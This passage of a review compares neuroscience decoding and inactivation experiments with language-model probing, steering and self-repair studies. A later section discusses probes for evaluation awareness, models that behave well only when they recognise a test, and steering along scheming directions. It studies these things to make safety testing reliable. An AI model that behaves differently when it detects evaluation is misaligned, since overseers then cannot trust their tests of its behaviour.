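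These results show that later areas can respond to a handful of neurons, which bears on a question that sparse coding left open. However, the animals had learned to detect artificial activity for a reward, and Dalgleish and colleagues found that learning could change how many neurons the mice needed. The experiments measure how little activity an animal can learn to notice, but not how many neurons it normally relies on when it feels an object.

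### The dispute over LIP

When a monkey reports the direction of moving dots by looking at one of two targets, some neurons in the parietal area LIP behave as if they were adding up the evidence. A neuron's firing rate climbs when the motion favours the target it responds to, and climbs faster when the motion is stronger. Many researchers therefore concluded that LIP either accumulates motion evidence from area MT or reflects its accumulation elsewhere.

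In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol. The monkeys watched a patch of drifting stripes for about a second, then reported the patch's overall direction by looking at a target.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
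| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices far better than MT neurons did, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on the judgements. The true effect may not have been zero, since the reported t-value suggests that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 2%. But even a 9% loss would be small compared with the effect of silencing MT.

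A failed injection could produce the same result, so Katz and colleagues injected the part of LIP where they had found the most neurons with typical LIP responses. In every session, recordings from electrodes a millimetre away showed that the neurons had fallen silent. They estimate that the drug silenced tissue within about 2.5 mm of the injection. The drug also affected behaviour in a task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. The monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

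The researchers also tested whether other parts of the brain had taken over for the silenced LIP. The LIP in the other hemisphere might have done so, but performance showed no clear change even in six sessions with both targets on the side that depended on the silenced LIP. Accuracy also did not change as a session went on, or in the 13 sessions in which the researchers also tested the monkeys during the injection. The monkeys did not start to rely more on the early or late part of the stimulus, as they might have if LIP normally held the running total. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may come from feedback or develop through long training. They acknowledge an earlier experiment in which electrical stimulation of LIP affected decisions, but point out that a current can also excite connected areas.

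Performance can change in two ways, which the standard curve for such tasks separates:

P(contralateral choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Contralateral means on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, and x is the strength of the motion, positive when the motion favours the contralateral target. The slope β measures sensitivity, and the midpoint α measures bias. The table shows how changing each one would affect a monkey's accuracy, assuming β is normally 2 and the motion has strength 1 in either direction.

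| Change to the curve | Correct when motion favours the contralateral target | Correct when motion favours the other target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Slope reduced by 68.5%, as for MT | 65% | 65% |
| Slope reduced by 3.7%, as for LIP | 87% | 87% |
| Midpoint shifted by 0.8 | 60% | 97% |

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found a pattern like the one in the last row. They suspected that earlier injections had missed many of the relevant neurons, so they first mapped where LIP neurons kept firing while a monkey planned an eye movement. This region was 6 to 10 mm long. They then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had flashed first. Three monkeys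 received muscimol. The fourth received clozapine, which silenced the neurons through a receptor that a virus had added.

All four monkeys made fewer contralateral choices in the first 100 trials after the first inactivation. In sessions with a reliable initial bias, they chose correctly on about 60% of trials when the evidence favoured the contralateral target, compared with 80% to 100% when it favoured the other target. The bias faded and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Effects on sensitivity were inconsistent between animals.

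Electrodes showed that the LIP neurons were still silent when the bias disappeared, and at the end of the experiment two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side. Other neurons had presumably taken over in the decision task, although Jeurissen and colleagues don't know whether these were in the rest of LIP, in the opposite hemisphere or in the frontal cortex. They argue that a lack of effect cannot rule out a causal role, because "causation does not imply necessity".

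Compensation alone does not explain the earlier result. Katz and colleagues' monkeys completed a median of 409 trials per session, and the analysis excluded only the first 10 to 30. A bias as large and lasting as the one Jeurissen and colleagues found should have been visible. Their explanation works only if the smaller injections caused a weaker bias, or one that nearby neurons corrected faster. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it by varying the injected volume in the same animals and task. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier display discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time. But Katz and colleagues also found no impairment in a few sessions with the traditional moving dots.

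It's also unclear whether the bias shows that the brain uses LIP's evidence to decide. Jeurissen and colleagues note that the LIP in each hemisphere represents evidence for both choices, so silencing one should mainly cause a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence. But silencing LIP in one hemisphere could also bias choices by upsetting the balance between the two sides in later areas. *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus* reports an effect of this kind in mice that had to detect touches. Silencing the touch area in one hemisphere shifted the animals' bias, while silencing it in both left the bias unchanged and made the mice about 12 percentage points less likely to detect a touch near the threshold. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres could help separate the two explanations if researchers measured the effect before other areas compensated.

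LIP may contribute to judging motion, but both laboratories' results are inconsistent with it being indispensable, at least when one hemisphere is silenced at a time. The choice probabilities did not indicate that the brain could make these decisions without it.

### What LIP might contribute

LIP may matter for aspects of a decision that these experiments did not measure. Katz and colleagues' monkeys always had to wait for the display to end, so the experiment could not detect a change in how long they took to decide. A newer paper, *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, reports that the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps control eye movements, plays a causal role in ending a decision. The finding comes from silencing part of the colliculus while recording from LIP. On this account, LIP accumulates the evidence and the colliculus detects when there is enough.

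In most decision tasks, one eye movement shows both what the monkey has decided and that it has finished deciding. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) separated the two. Two monkeys looked at a neutral target as soon as they had made up their minds, and only later looked at a target that indicated the direction they had chosen. The researchers recorded from 3,566 LIP neurons and trained one decoder to predict the end of the decision and another to predict the choice. The two decoders had almost perpendicular weights and relied on largely different neurons.

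However, from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, random fluctuations in the choice signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the signal for finishing. According to So and colleagues, this suggests that information passes from one group of neurons to the other. But both groups might receive the same signal from elsewhere, one sooner than the other. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* points out that recordings cannot distinguish neurons that accumulate evidence from neurons that read out evidence accumulated elsewhere. Researchers have not yet tested this by selecting neurons for what they encode and perturbing them while an animal accumulates evidence.

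The layout of the display may matter too. Katz and colleagues put a choice target, not the motion, in the silenced part of the visual field. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes work by Freedman and colleagues, whose monkeys sorted motion into arbitrary categories and responded with their hands. Their inactivation experiments indicated that LIP has a causal role in evaluating the stimulus itself. So LIP could help interpret what the monkey sees even if it contributes little to choosing between eye movements.

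### Silencing patches of IT cortex

In object recognition, inactivation gave decoding-based accounts a test they could have failed. Majaj and colleagues' match between decoders and people had left open whether recognition depends on IT. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, derived three predictions from the hypothesis that the brain reads object identity from neurons throughout inferior temporal (IT) cortex:

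- Silencing IT neurons should impair recognition.
- Silencing a small patch should impair some discriminations between objects but not others.
- The impaired discriminations should be those for which the neurons in that patch carry explicit information.

The researchers injected enough muscimol to silence a region about 2.5 mm across at each of 25 sites in two monkeys. They did not choose the sites for any known preference, such as for faces. An image of an object appeared for a tenth of a second, and the monkey then picked the matching object from two options, such as a dog and a chair. The images showed the objects from varied viewpoints, so the monkeys couldn't succeed by matching pictures.

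Averaged over all discriminations, d′ fell by 0.2. To compare the discriminations fairly, the researchers used half the trials to identify the most and least affected ones at each site, then measured the effects in the remaining trials. d′ fell by 0.44 for the most affected discriminations and by 0.06 for the least affected, which was not reliably different from zero. The researchers estimate that each patch was involved in about a quarter of the discriminations. Nearby patches affected similar discriminations.

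At 11 sites, the researchers had also recorded the local neurons' responses to the same images. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating two objects using these responses predicted how much the injection would impair that discrimination. Neither the strength of the neurons' responses to the objects nor decoders trained on a distant part of IT predicted the impairment. This is evidence against the common assumption that an area contributes most to judgements about the things that excite it most.

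The experiment is much stronger evidence of use than a decoder's accuracy. If IT had merely held a copy of the information, silencing it would not have impaired recognition, and a general disturbance would not have selectively impaired the discriminations that local activity predicted. But the experiment doesn't establish how later areas combine the signals. None of the classifiers predicted the impairments perfectly, and Rajalingham and DiCarlo had not recorded enough neurons to simulate removing one patch from a decoder of all of IT.

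Earlier work on face-selective parts of IT supports the same conclusion. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo found in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons* that suppressing groups of face-selective neurons made monkeys worse at telling male from female faces.

Removing large parts of IT has had surprisingly small effects. Rajalingham and DiCarlo cite a study in which removing the front of IT on both sides lowered monkeys' accuracy by only 10% to 15%, whereas a complete loss of the ability would have lowered it by 40%. Other areas may have taken over during recovery, and the tasks may have been too easy. *Object recognition in primates* argues that animals with nothing like the primate visual pathway can manage coarse recognition, such as spotting a predator, and that damage to IT most clearly impairs fine discriminations.

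### A reader with a spare copy

Inactivation experiments can miss information that an animal uses. Suppose areas A and B each hold a copy of the same signal, and either copy is enough for the animal to be right 90% of the time. The animal normally uses the copy in A. If experimenters silence A, the animal guesses for 20 trials and then switches to B.

| Area silenced | First 20 trials | Remaining 380 trials | Session average |
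|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A | 50% | 90% | 88% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who compared session averages would probably conclude that A makes no difference, although the animal relied on it completely until the injection. If the animal learned to switch immediately, later sessions would not show even the early drop. If it had always read both copies and could manage with either, silencing one would never have an effect. Recovery can be slower than in this example. With daily practice, Newsome and colleagues' monkeys regained their normal performance within a week of losing a small part of MT. A monkey that lost all of MT on one side also improved, but never fully recovered.

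Brief stimulation on random trials could reveal that the animal relies on A. If the researcher made A signal the wrong answer for a fraction of a second, the animal would make a mistake before it had reason to switch to B. The same stimulation of B would have no effect unless A was already silent.

Another approach is to silence areas in every combination. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. Let v(S) be the performance of the system when only the members of S are working. We add the members one at a time, in every possible order, and average the difference that member i makes when it joins:

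φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of members that joined before i. In the example, let v be the animal's eventual accuracy above chance, which is 40 percentage points with either or both areas working. Whichever area joins first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 20. This shows that both areas can support the choice, whereas silencing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. But the two areas get the same value even though the animal was using only one of them and the other was a spare. The Shapley value averages an area's contribution over all the damaged versions of the system, so it can differ from what the area contributes when everything is intact.

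Fakhar and colleagues applied a version of this method that follows contributions over time to an artificial network of 36 units, trained to continue an irregular series of numbers. A network of this size has about 69 billion combinations of working units, so they used a sample. The units' activity was a poor guide to their contributions. One unit's activity varied by less than 0.01, yet it contributed a great deal to the output because of what the rest of the network did with its signal. Other units had similar activity but very different contributions. These results show that activity can be misleading in small artificial networks, but not how often it is misleading in brains. The method also required silencing tens of thousands of combinations of units, which nobody can do in an animal.

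### Effects in distant areas

Silencing one area can disrupt others, so a change in behaviour after an injection does not show that the silenced neurons supplied the missing information. In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016) silenced a parietal area called CIP in macaques. The monkeys became worse at sorting objects by three-dimensional shape, but fMRI showed that activity in IT had also fallen. The impairment could have come from the loss of signals in CIP, weaker activity in IT or both. In *The effects of prefrontal cortex inactivation on object responses of single neurons*, Monosov, Sheinberg and Thompson similarly found that changing activity in the frontal eye field affected both the responses of IT neurons to objects and the monkeys' performance in a visual search.

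Researchers can look for these effects by recording elsewhere during the injection, but overall activity may not reveal them. In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, mice counted visual cues on either side of a virtual corridor while light inhibited one of two pathways through the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Inhibiting the two pathways pushed the animals' decisions in opposite directions. It also shifted population activity in the anterior cingulate cortex in opposite directions along the axis related to the decision, but it did not have opposite effects on that area's overall activity.

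### Patterns that do not occur naturally

Stimulation can also produce activity that never occurs naturally. In the earlier two-channel example, r₁ = s + n and r₂ = n, so subtracting r₂ from r₁ recovers the stimulus s, which is either +1 or −1. Suppose an animal's choice depends on this difference, and a researcher applies a current that adds 2 to r₂. The difference is now −1 when s is +1, and −3 when s is −1. Both are negative, so the animal gives the same answer every time. The researcher would see a strong, consistent effect from stimulating r₂, even though r₂ carries no information about the stimulus by itself. The effect does show that the animal's readout includes r₂. But a difference of −3 never occurs without the current, so the animal's response to it may reveal little about how its brain normally works.

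The MT experiment is less open to this objection, because the neurons' preferred direction predicted which way the current would push the choice. The objection is harder to rule out when researchers find only that stimulation changes behaviour. An electric current also makes many neurons fire together, at a rate the researcher sets, and it can excite fibres passing through to other areas. Muscimol silences cell bodies without affecting passing fibres, but it leaves a few millimetres of silent cortex surrounded by active cortex, which is also an unnatural pattern.

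### The format of a population and the effect of stimulation

A decoder may find the same information in two areas that contribute to behaviour in different ways. Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025), in *Linking neural population formatting to function*, tested whether the format of the information could predict what stimulation would do. Two monkeys estimated the direction of moving dots by looking at a point on a ring, and colours on the ring showed how much juice each answer would earn. Their answers were a compromise between the direction they saw and the larger reward. The researchers could decode both motion and reward from MT and from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions.

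The two areas combined information about direction and reward differently. In MT, the two lay along separate dimensions of population activity, so a decoder could read the direction without information about the reward. In the prefrontal cortex they shared dimensions, and the same pattern of activity could correspond to different directions depending on where the larger reward was. Ruff and colleagues built an artificial network with one module for each format. When they activated units in the module that resembled MT, the network usually chose a direction between the true motion and the units' preferred direction. Activating units in the other module led the network to choose one of those two directions, and almost never one in between.

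Stimulating the monkeys' brains had the same effects. Stimulating MT made the monkeys choose directions between the actual motion and the stimulated site's preferred direction. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex made them sometimes report one and sometimes the other. Prefrontal stimulation also had a much larger effect when the site's preferred direction would earn more juice, whereas the reward made little difference in MT. The researchers then made the motion fainter to check whether the areas differed only because the current was stronger relative to the visual signal in one of them. This increased the influence of stimulation in both areas, but the difference between them remained.

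The decoder's dictum does not distinguish between the two areas, since both contain decodable information about motion and reward. Their formats better predicted the effects of stimulation. But MT and the prefrontal cortex also differ in their inputs and in the areas they connect to, and the researchers had trained the two modules to do different jobs. The experiment therefore shows that format can predict the effect of stimulation, but does not establish that format is the cause. The effect also depended on the task. When every direction earned the same reward, stimulating MT occasionally made the monkeys choose one of the two directions if those directions were more than 150 degrees apart.

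## What language model probes show about what a model relies on

Language model researchers have argued about probes much as neuroscientists have argued about decoders. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes to extract parts of speech, sentence length and many other properties from language models' activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. But it remained unclear which of that information the models used to predict text, and some of the probes' high scores may have been due more to the probes themselves than to the models.

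### Control tasks

A probe for parts of speech could succeed without finding any grammar. It could recognise each word from its activations and memorise the label that usually goes with it. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Nothing about language connects a word with its random label, so a probe can do well on this control task only by memorising. They then defined

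selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 artificial neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its high score on the random labels suggests that this gain came from a greater capacity to memorise. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

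Hung and colleagues had used a similar check on monkey neurons when they assigned pictures to groups at random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the language version of the check doesn't resemble real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, because the control gives each word a single label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still used a control, shuffling labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning to check that its probes were not just detecting position. All 50 of its main probes beat their controls.

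High selectivity makes it more likely that the property is in the activations, but has no bearing on whether the model uses the property.

### Removing what a probe can find

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property, by deleting the property from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it used. If W holds the probe's weights, this step replaces the activations h with a projection Ph for which WPh = 0. They repeated the process, training each new probe on the remaining activations, until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

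The model was BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. It has 768 activations per token, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
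| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did no harm to the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm, far more than removing random directions. Across the six properties studied, the probe's accuracy for a property was almost unrelated to the harm from removing it (rank correlation 0.085), though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

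The result for phrases is weaker than it looks. In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.5%. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries a little. It may also have used them in earlier layers, since the researchers removed them only at the end. The method also leaves behind any information that a linear probe can't detect. The result for grammatical relations shows little about whether BERT uses them, because removing almost any 738 of the 768 directions would ruin the model.

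### Right answers behind wrong outputs

A model can also fail to use information that it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that assigned different words to two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and asked for the first key's word. In a harder version, they reassigned the same key several times and asked for its first value. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

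On trials where a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered with the wrong word from the list, the researchers trained a linear probe to recover the right word from the last layer's activations.

| Task | Filler length | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe's accuracy on wrong-word trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 20% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 tokens | 0% | 39.0% |
| One key, reassigned | 256 tokens | 7% | 35.4% |
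| One key, reassigned | 512 tokens | 0% | 12.4% |

The 0.739 figure is the highest of four, but all four are well above chance. The probe scored only 8% in the middle layer in the best condition, so most of the linearly readable information reached the answer position after that layer.

Karim and colleagues describe such failures with a ratio, η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H), where I is mutual information, V is the right word, H is the activations and Y is the word the model chooses. By the data processing inequality, η lies between 0 and 1. A low value means that the activations contain information about the right word that the model's choice does not reflect.

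In a brain, the same result would leave open whether another area used the information. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, only one step follows the last layer. It scales the activations and multiplies them by a known matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score. Information in the last layer can affect the output only through these scores. In another run of the two-key task, the right word's score trailed the best wrong word's by 1.81 on average, a gap at which the wrong word is about six times as probable. Some of the information that the probe found may have raised the right word's probability without making it the first choice.

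The models did much better when the researchers repeated the assignment every 128 tokens. In the two-key task with 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can do the task, but it doesn't locate the fault, because the repeats also bring the information closer. To locate the fault, Karim and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Across three model families, the results suggested that late attention layers, which move information between tokens, restored the right answer, and that late layers that process each token separately corrupted it.

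### Causal tokens with little to decode

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that information can be decodable without being used, and used without being decodable. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each as a token, to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and is used to produce the answer.

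One experiment used an image of two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B. The researchers patched shape A's activation from the middle layers of the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The model's answer changed from one to two, even though shape A was present in both images. Probes trained on shape tokens at that depth recovered the total count poorly. In the last layers, probes read the count from the shape tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token affected the answer only in the last layers.

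Each mismatch has a fairly ordinary explanation. The classifier reads the CLS token, so the shape tokens can't affect the answer after the last exchange of information between tokens. Patching the middle-layer CLS token may have no effect because later layers keep adding information from the shapes, which would correct the patched value. The token could still contribute to the count in a normal run. The linear probe's poor result shows only that the middle-layer shape tokens don't hold the count in a linear form. They probably hold a rough version of it, since patching them in images with three or four shapes moved the answer towards the right total but often fell short.

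### Predicting activations from features

Probe accuracies for different properties are hard to compare, because some properties are easier to decode than others. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead use an encoding probe, which predicts the model's activations from features such as the speaker's identity, the speech sounds and the acoustics, as encoding models do in neuroscience. They then leave out one set of features and measure how much less of the activations' variance the probe explains. This accounts for overlap between features. For example, leaving out grammatical labels would make no difference if they added nothing once the words were known.

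In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In the encoding probe, by contrast, speech sounds and acoustics each accounted for more of the activations than speaker identity did. When the model was retrained to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything in the top layers, although a probe could still decode speech sounds there. In BERT, words accounted for more than grammar, but each made its own contribution.

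Shen and colleagues stress that the method is observational. The variance a feature accounts for is also a doubtful guide to whether the model uses it, as Fakhar and colleagues showed with a small network. A feature could account for most of a layer's variance while later layers ignore it, or it could occupy a single low-variance direction that the answer depends on.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

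The most common causal test of a probe is steering, which adds the probe's direction to the model's activations while the model runs. If the model uses what the probe detects, its behaviour should change in the expected way. Recent results are mixed.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 500 stories each and divided the stories into 23,355 events. They trained probes on activations at the end of each event to predict whether coming events would change a character, a relationship or the world of the story. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead. Activations are computed from the text so far, which itself contains clues about where the story is going, so the researchers also trained equivalent predictors on general-purpose numerical summaries of that text. The probes clearly beat these predictors only for the next event.

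The models differed more under steering. In OLMo, steering along the direction for relationship events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, the model with the most accurate probes, steering either way lowered the share and made much of the text incoherent. This suggests that accurate decoding does not guarantee control over the output. Gemma may still use the information, because the steering layer or strength may have been wrong for that model.

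The direction that best detects a property may also be the wrong one to push. In the earlier two-channel example, r₁ = s + n and r₂ = n, and the best decoder is r₁ − r₂. The average responses to the two stimuli differ only in r₁, so a push along the mean difference changes only r₁. If later layers read only r₁, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes what they read by 1, and an equal push along the decoder's direction changes it by 0.71. If they read r₁ − r₂ instead, the push along the mean difference still changes it by 1, but the push along the decoder's direction changes it by 1.41. Which direction has more effect is therefore a clue to how later layers read the activations.

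Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in three language models with a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as true and false answers, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, w also corrects for variation within the groups, as the best linear readout does in the formula for noisy neurons.

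The researchers scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, which is the same calculation as choice probability. For truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, the best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. To compare steering, the researchers set each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best steering direction also lay closer to the mean difference, although the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference did.

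The reasoning in the two-channel example suggests that later layers read truthfulness along a direction closer to the mean difference than to the best probe. This is only suggestive, because the networks aren't linear. But Sadeghi and Becker could predict roughly where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference mattered.

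Choosing a better direction does not always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could predict from activations whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. The paper also tested seven ways of choosing a direction to improve the answers, including the probe's weights and the mean difference. None produced a consistent gain, though the tests were small.

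### Confidence and awareness of being tested

The clearest positive result is evidence that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, adapted a design from animal research in which an animal can decline a test when unsure. They first asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions without letting them abstain, and recorded the probability each model gave its answer. They then asked the same questions and allowed abstention. Lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also steered activations along the difference between high- and low-confidence trials. Raising confidence made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the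 model abstain more.

For the steering experiment, the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, which weakens the result. A direction built from that difference might act partly on the tendency to abstain, not only on confidence in the answer. In their statistical analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, but that shift is nearly the same thing as abstaining less. The finding from the first two rounds doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence in a round where the models couldn't abstain.

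A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety tests misleading. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they mentioned a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet prompts with more test-like probe scores were hardly more likely to make a model write that it was being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. A strong correlation would have been hard to find, however, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses did not mention being tested.

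Steering in the test-like direction nevertheless raised the models' scores for such remarks by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can affect what models write, even though its normal variation barely predicts those remarks. This result doesn't show whether the direction also affects how well they behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which trained probes on 35 models, reports that changing behaviour took strong steering across several layers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a model produced a marker more often when its prompt looked like a test. Stating in the prompt that it was or wasn't a test changed how often the marker appeared more than steering did.

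A steering effect can also be less specific than it appears. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered one model along directions associated with scheming and along others associated with flattering the user. Both kinds of steering increased the model's awareness of being tested by a similar amount. An experimenter who had tried only the scheming directions might have attributed the effect to scheming.

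### Greedy probes and tests of generalisation

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's complaint that decoders use any difference between conditions applies at least as strongly to language models. A model's activations often have thousands of dimensions, so by Cover's result a linear probe can fit any labelling of a few thousand training examples. Testing on held-out examples can reveal such overfitting, but not whether the probe is using another real difference that accompanies the one of interest.

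Test questions, for instance, tend to come in a fixed layout, unlike ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and user conversations, then rewrote the conversations in the layout of a benchmark. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, even though they came from real users. It also classified every conversational item from a test dataset as ordinary use. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style.

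A second probe, trained on both layouts in both contexts, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. Devbunova takes this as evidence that a probe can learn the context when layout no longer predicts it. But the training and test items came from the same four collections, one of which another language model had written, so the probe might have learned to recognise the collections instead. Testing it on a fifth collection would help show whether it had. Heidari and colleagues' probe is less likely to have this problem, because the prompts that defined its direction differed in only a few words. However, they measured its accuracy on a benchmark and a set of user conversations, where differences in layout could still have improved its score.

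### Signals that follow the answer

Neuroscientists found that some choice signals in sensory areas come from the decision instead of contributing to it. Similarly, a probe applied to generated text can detect a result of the model's answer instead of a cause. Once a model has written its answer, the activations for every later token can carry that answer, because the model's output becomes part of its input. A deception probe trained on those tokens might detect only that the text contains a false statement, not what led the model to write it.

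The usual precaution is to read the activations earlier. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to predict whether a model could answer a question, using activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. This rules out signals from the answer, but an early signal isn't necessarily a cause. In Huang and Chang's model, the CLS token contained the count several layers before patching that token had any effect.

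### Self-repair

A transformer language model can also compensate for disabled components, and it can do so within a single run, without learning anything, whereas an animal may need many trials, as the monkeys did when researchers silenced LIP. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They disabled the attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) that normally supply "Mary". Other heads, which had contributed little before, then supplied it.

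*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found similar compensation after removing whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that the repair is usually incomplete and varies a lot from one prompt to the next. Part of the repair occurs because a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before it scores the vocabulary. Removing one contribution therefore makes the remaining ones larger, even if no other component responds to the removal.

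Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the right word. When a researcher removes it, head B adds 1.5 more than it did, and the score falls by only 0.5, so A appears to contribute a quarter of what it does in a normal run. But the researcher can repeat the run with A removed and B fixed at its original value, and the score will then fall by the full 2. An experimenter who silences part of a brain with muscimol can't hold the rest at the values it would have had without the injection. Elazar and colleagues' method largely avoids the problem because it removes information at the end of the model, where few later steps could compensate.

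### Unnatural activations and the dispute over subspaces

Steering can push a model into states that no prompt would produce. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength. At the highest strength that Jung and colleagues used, 7 of 100 OLMo stories contained no events. Jung and colleagues also found that steering in a random direction reduced the share of relationship events, so researchers need to compare any change in behaviour with the effect of random pushes of the same size.

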